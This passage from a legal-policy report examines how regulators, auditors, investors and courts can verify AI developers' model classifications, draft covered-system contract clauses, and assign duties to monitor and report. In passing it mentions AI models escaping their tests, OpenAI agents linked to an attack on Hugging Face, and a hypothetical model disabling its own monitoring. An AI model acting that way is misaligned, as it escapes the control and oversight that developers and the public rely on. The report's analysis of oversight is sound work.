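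"Major new model" has no compute threshold, so the 2024 wording could include a powerful model trained with less than 10^26 operations. It could also leave out a model that a company uses only internally, because it has no release date. The developer and the agency have to agree on what to test and what to keep confidential. The institute did publish some results, including a joint report with its British counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

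In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious promise, to host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links Amodei's essay to the growing number of models that had escaped their tests.

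Embedded evaluators could see more than any regulator, including models in training and models the company will never sell. But an evaluator working under a voluntary pledge has only the access the company grants. The company can pick the evaluator, close off a project or insist on secrecy, unless it signs a contract that prevents this. A good contract would give the evaluator a list of all large training runs and the right to publish conclusions without the company's approval.

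METR and Redwood Research's investigations of the Hugging Face attack show how much the terms matter. METR's August report covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, which outsiders can hardly study without OpenAI's records. It also covered a model OpenAI had never released, which EU officials might have no right to examine. In that respect, OpenAI gave the investigators more than the law clearly required.

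OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only one week, about an eighth of the time between its staff first noticing related behaviour and the company connecting its agents with the attack. The investigators could explain what the agents did that week, but not OpenAI's earlier decisions.

| Route | Models in scope | Who chooses the subject | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission | The Commission must protect business secrets |
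| EU evaluations | The same, with wider grounds for the upper tier | The AI Office | The same, and outside experts must keep information secret |
| Illinois audit | Large developers' frontier models, and perhaps compute records for others | The Act, though the developer picks the auditor | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| CAISI agreements | Major new models, under the 2024 agreements | The developer and CAISI | The agreement sets the terms |
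| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company opens to them | The company | The company's terms apply |
| METR and Redwood, 2026 | Models in the Hugging Face attack, 7 to 13 July | OpenAI | The investigators published their findings |

### Checking a model that was left out

A right to inspect covered models doesn't help much if the developer has wrongly classified a model as uncovered. In the earlier example, a developer's model passes 10^26 only because of its reinforcement learning. If the developer forgets to count that stage, it will wrongly conclude that the model isn't a frontier model. The evidence of the mistake is in the model's training logs, but an inspector can't open them if the right to inspect covers only models that the developer has classified as frontier models.

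If the same company has enough revenue and admits that another of its models is above the threshold, it will at least have an Illinois auditor who can ask about its other models. It will have no auditor if this is its only large model, so the audit is weakest against a company that wrongly believes, or pretends, that the Act doesn't apply to it at all.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted a subpoena by arguing that the federal wage law didn't cover them. The US Supreme Court held that the agency could demand their records to find out whether it did. California's Supreme Court relied on that decision in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) to uphold subpoenas from the state's Attorney General. An AI company therefore probably can't defeat a subpoena just by saying its models are too small to be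 covered. The harder problem is that officials won't send one unless they already suspect the company.

The EU has less of a problem at the 10^25 threshold because it can also question providers of general-purpose models below it. But it has the same problem with a company that says its model isn't general-purpose or isn't on the EU market. Article 91 is addressed to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and such a company would deny being one.

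### Inspecting classification records

The narrowest remedy is a right to inspect the records behind a classification. A state could require any developer that uses more than 10^25 operations on a model, a tenth of the current threshold, to keep a signed calculation and the logs that support it. Officials or an auditor could then check the total number of operations without gaining any control over how the company runs models below the current threshold. The requirement would add only about fifteen publicly known models, by Epoch AI's May 2026 count.

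Developers have reason to worry about revealing the size and dates of a training run, because a rival could infer how large the next model will be and when to expect it. That is a reason for confidentiality, and the state could let inspectors read the logs on the company's premises. Cooley also warns that an audit report may give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's weaknesses and later become evidence against it. This is a weaker objection, because finding violations is part of what inspections are for.

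Security is a stronger objection to sharing weights than to sharing compute records, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. A list of chip-hours would reveal only some commercial information. A legislature that wants to verify exclusions doesn't need the deep access that the EU Regulation allows, at least while the coverage test is based on compute.

Companies might also claim legal privilege if their lawyers prepare the classification. A court would probably protect the lawyers' advice but not the underlying facts, such as how many chips ran and for how long. A statute could avoid most of these disputes by requiring engineers to record the facts in a separate document.

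### A register of training runs

A register would go further by having developers tell the government about each large training run when it starts, much as Executive Order 14110 did. Officials would then know which companies to question. If a developer rents its chips, they could also check the register against the cloud company's records. A dishonest developer could leave a run out, but concealing a specific fact is easier to punish than interpreting a definition optimistically.

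The register would need strong protection, because it would list models whose existence isn't public. Officials would need only the developer's name, the start date, the planned compute and a contact, with an update if the plan changes. They wouldn't need the weights or the training data. Registering would take honest companies very little effort. The register would be most useful for companies without an auditor, since nobody else regularly asks them about their training.

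### Whistleblower channels

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a classification is wrong. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. Its special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, including when they report that the company has broken the Act. But the person who notices missing compute may well be an engineer who runs the chips. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

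Illinois deals with this more directly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act gives certain employees special protection and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. An engineer who reports a violation because of an honest miscount of operations should therefore have some protection.

The EU's new reporting tool is open to people who work with providers of any general-purpose model, whatever its training compute. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to keep reports confidential. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel for reporting its provider. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to report that a model sold in Europe was actually trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. But EU protection against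 retaliation might be hard to enforce against an American employer, so the engineer should get advice on California law before sending anything.

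## Writing and interpreting a covered-system clause in a contract

An investor, customer or insurer can bargain for information that no statute gives it, including information about models a developer never sells. It has to get the wording right before signing, because courts rarely add an information right that the parties left out.

Suppose an investment fund is buying shares in an AI company, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. The fund wants early notice of the company's most powerful models and a way to verify what the company tells it. The company sells a model called Heron 2, which took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and plans to use 2 × 10^26 to train Heron 3. The company, its models and the clause below are invented.

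### A first draft

1. "Covered System" means any AI model that the Company trains with more than 10^26 FLOP.
2. Heron 2 is also a Covered System.
3. A later version of a Covered System is a Covered System.
4. A model can be a Covered System even if the Company only uses it internally.
5. Models for research or testing are not Covered Systems.
6. The Company shall notify the Fund before it releases a Covered System or starts using one internally.
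7. The Company shall give this notice at least 30 days in advance.
8. The Fund may inspect the Company's records on Covered Systems once a year.
9. The Fund shall keep what it learns confidential.
10. The Company shall decide in good faith whether a model is a Covered System.

The threshold is the same as in the state laws, so the company can use one calculation for both. The parties identified Heron 2 by name because it is below the threshold.

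Suppose the company starts selling Heron 2 as "Kestrel". If only the name changes, the fund should win any dispute, because a new name doesn't change which model the parties meant. If the company first fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations, the fund has to show that Kestrel is a "later version" of Heron 2 rather than a new product. It would probably still win, but not until long after the notice was due.

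Next, the company distils Heron 3 into Heron Mini, using 8 × 10^24 operations. Heron Mini has its own weights and is far below the threshold. Few people would call it a later version of Heron 3, so the fund gets no notice.

Finally, the company connects a planning model (6 × 10^25 operations) and a coding model (5 × 10^25) to make an agent that can work alone for days. Together they took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but part 1 covers a "model", and neither is above the threshold. The fund could point to the word "System" in the defined term, but courts usually follow the definition rather than the wording of the term itself.

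The draft has other weaknesses. An AI company can call almost any internal model "research", so part 5 may undo part 4. Part 8 doesn't let the fund check a model that the company says isn't covered. Part 9 could stop the fund from showing records to its own technical adviser or warning the authorities about a danger. Part 10 lets the company decide whether it owes the notice.

### The redraft

| Part | Wording |
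|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | A Covered System is any AI model that the Company has trained, or plans to train, with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting every stage of training and the generation of private training data. |
| 2. Named models | Heron 2, meaning the weights that Schedule 1 identifies, is a Covered System under any name. |
| 3. Successors and derivatives | So is (a) any model that the Company makes by changing a Covered System's weights; (b) any model above 10^24 FLOP that the Company deliberately trains on a Covered System's outputs, directly or through another model; and (c) any agent or product that contains a Covered System, or whose models together took more than 10^26 FLOP, counting shared training once. |
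| 4. Internal models | Parts 1 to 3 apply whether or not the Company releases the model or system. |
| 5. Exclusions | The only exclusions are the models that Schedule 2 names. |
| 6. Triggers | The Company shall notify the Fund before it starts training a Covered System, first uses one internally for anything except testing, or releases one. It shall also notify the Fund if anyone takes a Covered System's weights or if one gets out of a test environment. |
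| 7. Notice period | 30 days before a planned event, and 72 hours after the Company learns of an incident. A monthly list is enough for changes that used less than 0.1 per cent of the original model's compute. |
| 8. Records and audit | The Company shall keep compute, training and safety-test records for five years for every model above 10^24 FLOP. Twice a year, an independent expert whom the Fund chooses may inspect them, including records of models that the Company considers outside the definition. |
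| 9. Confidentiality | The Fund and its advisers shall keep the records confidential, but may use them to enforce this agreement and may report a serious danger or suspected breach of law to a public authority. |
| 10. Doubtful cases | If the parties disagree, an independent expert decides within 20 days, applying parts 1 to 5. The body that Schedule 3 names appoints the expert if the parties can't agree on one. Until the decision, the Company shall treat the system as covered. |

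Kestrel is now covered under parts 2 and 3(a), Heron Mini under 3(b) and the agent under 3(c). The word "deliberately" in 3(b) matters because almost any new model now learns from some AI-generated text on the internet. Counting shared training once can also change whether a system is covered. If the planning and coding models were both built from one base model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, the agent's total would be 7 × 10^25 and it would not be covered.

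The company will object that part 3(a) covers every small update, so part 7 allows a monthly list. The limit for that list is low because even a little further training can greatly improve a model at some tasks.

The redraft still does not cover an agent that the company builds on another developer's model if that model's training compute is undisclosed. It also does not cover a small model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to compute. The parties could add any system that reaches a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. They should specify the version of the framework in force at signing, because otherwise the company could change its obligations under the contract by revising the framework.

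Companies already negotiate some of these points. In December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to Grok Build, the SpaceX-owned coding tool formerly called Cursor. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes the GPT-6 "family" of models and stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. A family is broader than a list of named models, but the contract still needs a rule for deciding which models belong to it. Restricting the use of outputs is the natural way to control distillation.

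### How a court would read the clause

If the parties chose Delaware law, a judge there would ask what the words would mean to a reasonable outsider, not what either side privately intended. An English judge would do much the same but give more attention to the background both parties knew. If the company gives 50,000 people a "preview" of Heron 3, a judge would probably call that a release in the ordinary sense, whatever the marketing staff call it. Parties who want "release" to mean something else should define it in the contract.

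Judges also read the contract as a whole and try to give every part some effect, which could help the fund with the first draft's research exclusion. In a recent Delaware case, Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met certain milestones. It had to put the same effort into the robots as into its own "priority" devices, but the contract let it consider ten listed factors. Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, rejected a reading that would have let the company disregard the milestones whenever they conflicted with its business interests. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, explain that the ten factors couldn't "swallow" the main duty. By the same reasoning, a judge might read "research or testing" narrowly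 so that part 4 still covered some internal models, but the fund would be unwise to depend on that.

When a contract lists some items and omits similar ones, judges often infer that the parties left the others out on purpose. Part 6 of the redraft lists stolen weights and escapes from testing, so if a model disables its own monitoring but stays in the test environment, the company can argue that it owes no incident notice. The words "including but not limited to" weaken this inference but can lead to disputes about how far the list extends. It's better to name any item whose omission would matter a lot.

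Courts usually read an unclear term against its drafter only as a last resort. This rule has little force between a fund and a company whose lawyers negotiated every line, and such contracts often exclude it. It is more useful to a small business that accepted a developer's standard terms with no chance to change them.

A term can also be too uncertain to enforce. In *Scammell v. Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to supply a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms varied widely and the parties hadn't settled which they meant. A promise to give notice of "frontier models" might be enforceable, since judges try to uphold commercial agreements and could hear evidence on how the industry uses the phrase, but a promise to notify the fund about "such models as the parties later agree" probably wouldn't be. The redraft avoids the problem by giving an expert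 the question and the rules for answering it.

### Why good faith rarely fills the gap

Every Delaware contract contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise not to act arbitrarily or unreasonably in a way that deprives the other side of what it bargained for. A fund that had signed the first draft might argue that the covenant entitled it to hear about Heron Mini, but *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) is a large obstacle to that argument.

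Two retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen owned shares that the firm could buy back at book value starting two years after they retired. According to Potter Anderson's *Nemec v. Shrader*, the firm bought them back in April 2008 for $162.46 a share. When it later sold its government business, the remaining shareholders received more than $700 a share. The retired officers said that the directors had known the sale was coming, and that the timing moved $60 million to the other shareholders, including about $6 million to the directors.

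The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them by three votes to two. The contract let the firm choose when to buy, and the majority wouldn't imply a term that contradicted an express right. Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Duty of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2010) quotes the court's description of the covenant as "a limited and extraordinary legal remedy". The dissenters would have required the firm to show that it was also pursuing a legitimate interest of its own. If that test were the law, it would help a fund whose developer had changed a model's classification just to avoid a notice.

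The court has kept to this approach. Chief Justice Strine (2015), in *Nationwide Emerging Managers, LLC v. Northpointe Holdings, LLC*, wrote that a party with regrets can't use the covenant to get in court what it couldn't get in negotiations. The Johnson & Johnson case examined more closely what counts as a gap. One milestone required a regulatory clearance known as 510(k). The US Food and Drug Administration then required a different review, called De Novo, for the robot's first use instead. The trial judge treated approval by the new route as equivalent. The Supreme Court reversed that part because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term for it. It still upheld most of the award of more than $1 billion because the company had also neglected later milestones that could still be met.

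The comparison with compute is close, because everyone in the industry knows that better methods can make a compute threshold out of date. A Delaware judge would therefore probably hold the fund to the measure it chose, just as the sellers of Auris were held to 510(k). Holmes and colleagues advise parties to write "alternative or successor pathways" into a milestone, as part 3 of the redraft does.

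The covenant is more useful where a contract gives one side discretion. Under part 10 of the first draft, the company couldn't honestly decide that Heron 3 was a research model while preparing to sell it. But the fund would have to prove bad faith, probably from internal documents it had no right to see.

False assurances made outside the contract can support a separate fraud claim. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the company's chief executive had described one milestone as almost certain without mentioning a patient's death in a study and the investigation that followed. The court upheld the fraud claim because the sellers had never clearly promised that they weren't relying on statements outside the contract. If the AI company's chief executive tells the fund that no other large models exist, the fund should refuse to promise that it isn't relying on such statements. Better still, it should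 have the company warrant in the contract that a schedule lists every model above 10^24 FLOP.

### Good faith in England

English law has no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts, but a judge can sometimes imply one from what the parties must have intended. The best-known example is *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, a 2013 decision of the High Court of England and Wales. Yam Seng had the right to sell Manchester United fragrances in duty-free shops. Its supplier, ITC, let it believe that the ordinary retail price in Singapore was going up, though ITC knew it was not. The judge held that the contract contained an implied duty of honesty and that ITC had broken it.

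He read into the contract a promise that ITC wouldn't knowingly give false information, but not a promise that everything it said would be true. He also said that staying silent can be dishonest when a party learns that something it said earlier is wrong. If the AI company told the fund in January that no model was above 10^26 FLOP, and found in March that reinforcement learning had taken one above that threshold, it might have to correct itself even without a notice clause.

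The judge said that "relational" contracts may also require a party to share information without being asked. These are long-term arrangements that depend on cooperation and trust, such as some joint ventures and distributorships. He thought it arguable that ITC had to tell Yam Seng about changes in delivery dates, but didn't decide the point because Yam Seng hadn't argued it. Later English judges have found duties of good faith in some relational contracts without accepting a general rule.

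*Yam Seng* would help a fund with a carefully drafted clause less than the fund might expect. The contract in that case was a bare outline, and the judge thought the parties to such a contract were more likely to have left something unsaid than the parties to a detailed, professional one. A clause with ten precise parts on notice and audit suggests that the parties wrote down all the information rights they wanted.

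### Records, audits and shareholders' rights

An audit right covers only the records that the clause describes. In *Transport for Greater Manchester v. Thales*, the supplier of a tram control system claimed extra money and time, then refused to hand over much of what its customer requested to check those claims. The customer relied on a clause, quoted in Fenwick Elliott's *Transport for Greater Manchester v Thales Transport & Security Ltd*, that required the supplier to keep "accurate, up-to-date and complete records relating to its obligations" for at least 12 years, in a form suitable for inspection.

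For the fund, "relating to its obligations" is better wording than "on Covered Systems" because it includes records such as a calculation that puts a model just below 10^26 FLOP. That model isn't a Covered System, but the calculation relates to the company's obligation to identify which models are. The Thales clause also required the supplier to create and keep the records. Without such a duty, a company could respond to an inspection request by truthfully saying that it had deleted its logs.

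As a shareholder, the fund also has a statutory right to inspect a Delaware corporation's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Before March 2025, section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law didn't define books and records, and judges sometimes ordered companies to produce emails when formal records weren't enough. The legislature then narrowed the right to a list of mainly formal documents, including board minutes, materials the board received for its decisions, annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. The shareholder must describe its purpose and the documents with reasonable particularity, and the documents must specifically relate to that purpose.

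A judge can still order the company to produce substitutes if it never kept minutes or certain other core records. To get any other record, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential.

| What the fund wants to see | Section 220 since March 2025 | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes about Heron 3 | Yes, for a proper purpose | Only if they are compute, training or test records |
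| Safety report the board used in approving the release | Yes, for a proper purpose | Yes |
| Training logs for a model just below the threshold | Rarely | Yes |
| Engineers' messages about an escape from testing | Rarely | Probably not, though the company must report the escape |
| Notice before training starts | No | Yes |

The change in Delaware makes a contract more valuable, because the statute now mostly gives access to what directors saw. An engineer's estimate that never reached the board may be the only evidence that a model was misclassified. The fund would benefit from using its rights under both the contract and the statute, since board papers can show whether directors knew about a model missing from the company's notices.

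### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

For several years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition would be hard to apply in court because the parties would have to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and how skilled the humans in the comparison are.

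A 2023 agreement reportedly used a more measurable test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Because this test was based on investor returns, a profitable but unremarkable product might meet it even if a far more capable model, kept for OpenAI's own researchers, did not.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, to settle doubtful cases (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would have ended in 2030 in any case. Those rights covered models meant only for internal use or research, which most public pledges leave out. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself, compute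 thresholds would have applied to its models.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the compute thresholds, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the AGI clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products, so Microsoft's access to internal-only models has probably shrunk.

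In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), citing Axios, quotes him as saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Under the old terms, formally declaring AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

Two companies decided that dates and a payment cap were safer than a definition of AGI, which worked because they were dividing money. A fund that wants to be told about dangerous models can't use a date instead, because the danger depends on the model. It can use measurable tests wherever possible and leave only the remaining cases to an expert, as the redraft does.

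### When a public pledge binds

The fund might try to avoid the negotiation by relying on safety commitments the company has already published. A pledge becomes a contract only if it is a definite offer, someone accepts it, and that person gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A promise to the whole world can meet these conditions. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The Court of Appeal made it pay. The advertisement told readers exactly what to do, and the company had said it had £1,000 in the bank to show it was serious.

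AI safety pledges rarely ask anyone to do anything, so there is usually nothing to accept. American courts have also been reluctant to turn general company policies into contracts. In *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004), a federal judge in Minnesota held that an airline's online privacy policy was not a contract with its passengers, who hadn't claimed to have read it.

A promise to one business partner, however, can be binding. In *Yam Seng*, the supplier wrote letters giving the dates on which products "will" be launched. The England and Wales High Court held that these were binding side promises, because the wording was categorical and the supplier knew that Yam Seng would plan around the dates. An AI developer that writes to a customer, "We will send you our test results before every release", could bind itself in the same way, but "We currently intend to share results"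 probably wouldn't be binding.

Promissory estoppel can sometimes enforce a promise without consideration. In the United States, a person generally has to show that the company made a clear promise, that they reasonably relied on it in a way the company should have expected, and that only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice. A hospital that cancelled its own security tests because a developer had promised to supply outside ones might succeed, but someone who only felt reassured by a pledge would not. Phrases such as "as appropriate" in the Seoul commitments make it difficult to show a clear promise. The doctrine is weaker in England, where it normally works as a defence and can't create a new claim.

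Liability for deception doesn't require a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against material statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers. California's Unfair Competition Law covers fraudulent business practices and is the basis of the state's current suit against OpenAI. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a claim proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Since 2004, a private person suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the Attorney General doesn't have to show such a loss.

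Suppose a company announces, "We test every frontier model before release", but privately counts a model as "frontier" only if it beats all its rivals' models. If the company then sells a powerful model that falls short of that standard without testing it, the statement is true by the company's definition but could still mislead customers, who would reasonably expect it to cover the company's main products. The company can reduce this risk by publishing its definition beside the promise. Weaker wording, such as "We aim to test our models", is also safer for the company but gives everyone else less assurance.

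Reuters reports that a federal jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's original nonprofit mission because he had sued too late. The case therefore didn't settle how far OpenAI's early promises bound the company.

OpenAI made firmer commitments in 2025, when it needed the Attorneys General of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, describes a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California. One of its terms gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The site criticizes the fact that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the for-profit board, but Christiano's appointment met the memorandum's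 requirement to add one.

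## How courts set the extent of duties to monitor and report

American judges start from the rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from somebody else. A company that learns of a danger and keeps quiet is not liable to the people who get hurt unless a statute, a contract or an exception made by earlier judges makes it liable. The exceptions matter for AI because the reporting statutes leave out so much. If a man tells a chatbot about an attack he is planning and then kills eight people, the death toll is far below the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any duty the developer had to call the police would have to come from tort law (the law of civil wrongs) or from other law that applies to companies generally.

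### Voluntary undertakings

A company that volunteers to protect people can be liable if it does the job carelessly. Courts often rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. The section applies when someone provides a service to another party, should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it, and performs it without reasonable care. The injured person must also prove that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider had taken over a duty the other party owed to the injured person, or that the harm resulted from someone relying on the work. The section covers only physical harm, so a business that just loses money in a hack has no claim under it.

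The duty covers only the task that the company took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said that silicone breast implants had made them ill sued Dow Chemical, part-owner of the manufacturer, Dow Corning. They argued that Dow Chemical owed them a duty of care because it had studied the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning. California's Supreme Court disagreed because Dow Chemical had taken on research into silicones in general, while Dow Corning had remained responsible for making sure the implants were safe.

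By the same reasoning, an AI developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons has to run that test carefully, but hasn't taken on a duty to find every other danger. METR and Redwood Research, which agreed to examine one week of the Hugging Face attack, didn't take on a duty to investigate the weeks before it.

Someone who volunteers to do a job and doesn't finish it may not be liable for harm that follows. *Paz v. State of California* (2000) concerned a crash at an intersection where a builder had agreed to install traffic signals but hadn't yet done so. California's Supreme Court held that the delay hadn't made the intersection more dangerous than it already was. A developer that promises outside testing and never arranges it could make the same argument, unless someone had relied on the promise.

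### Warnings after a sale and warnings about a person

Manufacturers sometimes have to warn people about a danger they discover after selling a product. General Motors learned that the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks could fail, and told its dealers to fix them but didn't tell the owners. At one dealership, a mechanic forgot that the Buick he was moving had no brakes and crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company should have warned owners promptly. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), the same court refused to extend this to a duty to recall or repair products.

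The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* requires a seller to give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given one. This duty applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is great enough to justify the effort of warning people. The seller must also be able to identify people who are at risk and probably don't know about the danger, and to reach them with a warning they can use.

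A developer that runs its model on its own servers could easily meet these conditions, because it can show a notice to every user. But a developer that has published the weights may not know who is running them. The duty might therefore be weaker for open models, even though their developers can't withdraw them. All this assumes that a court treats an AI model as a product, which developers dispute.

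The best-known duty to warn others about a dangerous person comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her. Ordinarily, people have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers, but California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient justified an exception. A therapist who decides that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have decided so under professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

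The court soon limited this duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn the local parents or even the police, because he hadn't named a victim. A California statute now makes therapists liable in such cases only when a patient has communicated to them a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It protects therapists from liability if they make reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

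### What directors have to watch

In company law, courts consider whether directors tried to find out what was happening in their company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules apply to their directors. The main case is *In re Caremark* (1996), which followed an investigation of a healthcare company for paying doctors to refer patients. The company had to pay about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system. In his view, only a sustained or systematic failure to oversee the company would make them liable.

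Delaware's Supreme Court later divided such claims into two types. Shareholders can show that directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored the information it produced. Either way, shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

For years, almost no lawsuit over directors' failure to monitor their company survived a motion to dismiss. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and never received bad inspection results. The company replied that its managers had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because food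 safety was "mission critical" and the directors themselves had to try to monitor it.

Two years later the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, applied this to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the main claims proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Neither decision was a finding after trial that the directors had acted in bad faith. The judges left boards free to design their own reporting systems.

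But Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds in 2022. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The board had assigned cybersecurity to its committees but allegedly heard nothing from them on the subject for more than two years. Glasscock thought the oversight was poor but saw no bad faith. He also distinguished business risk from breaches of "positive law", meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. Blue Bell and Boeing made products under detailed safety rules, whereas the SolarWinds shareholders couldn't point to a law that the company had broken by being hacked. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision.

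SB 53 probably makes part of AI safety a matter of legal compliance rather than business risk. Before 2026, a board that never asked about dangerous models could have called them a business risk, as SolarWinds' directors did with cybersecurity. The law now requires a large frontier developer to follow its published framework, which must cover how the company ensures that staff follow it. Directors who never ask whether they do are ignoring a legal duty that concerns the company's main product, which is close to what the Blue Bell shareholders alleged.

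The change is narrower than it first appears:

- SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so a board's neglect of smaller dangers may still count as business risk.
- A board that receives regular reports and makes a bad decision is usually safe.
- Only shareholders can bring these claims, on the company's behalf, and they must show that the company lost something. The Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

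Larger losses could come from lawsuits, lost customers or a forced pause. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack also makes it harder for OpenAI's directors to say later that nobody had warned them. The White House Accord could have a similar effect, though it isn't positive law. It calls for a board committee, and minutes showing that the committee had read a warning and done nothing would help shareholders prove that the directors knew.

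### Silence and half-truths to investors

A company that says nothing faces less risk of liability under securities law. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply reduce demand for this fuel from 2020, but Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage, its share price fell by about 41 per cent. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against misleading statements in the sale of securities. Moab argued that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the expected fall in demand.

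In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the disclosure. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them that he had dessert.

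Suppose an AI company sells shares and doesn't mention that an agent got out of a test environment. Under *Macquarie*, its silence alone doesn't break Rule 10b-5. If it tells investors that it "investigates every alert" but omits that staff let the test continue after an alert, it has told a half-truth. Investors would still have to prove that the omission was important, that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies to developers that aren't listed on a stock exchange.

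The decision doesn't excuse a company from other disclosure rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce the regulation on trends, and investors can sue if a company leaves required information out of the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public.

### When information becomes reportable

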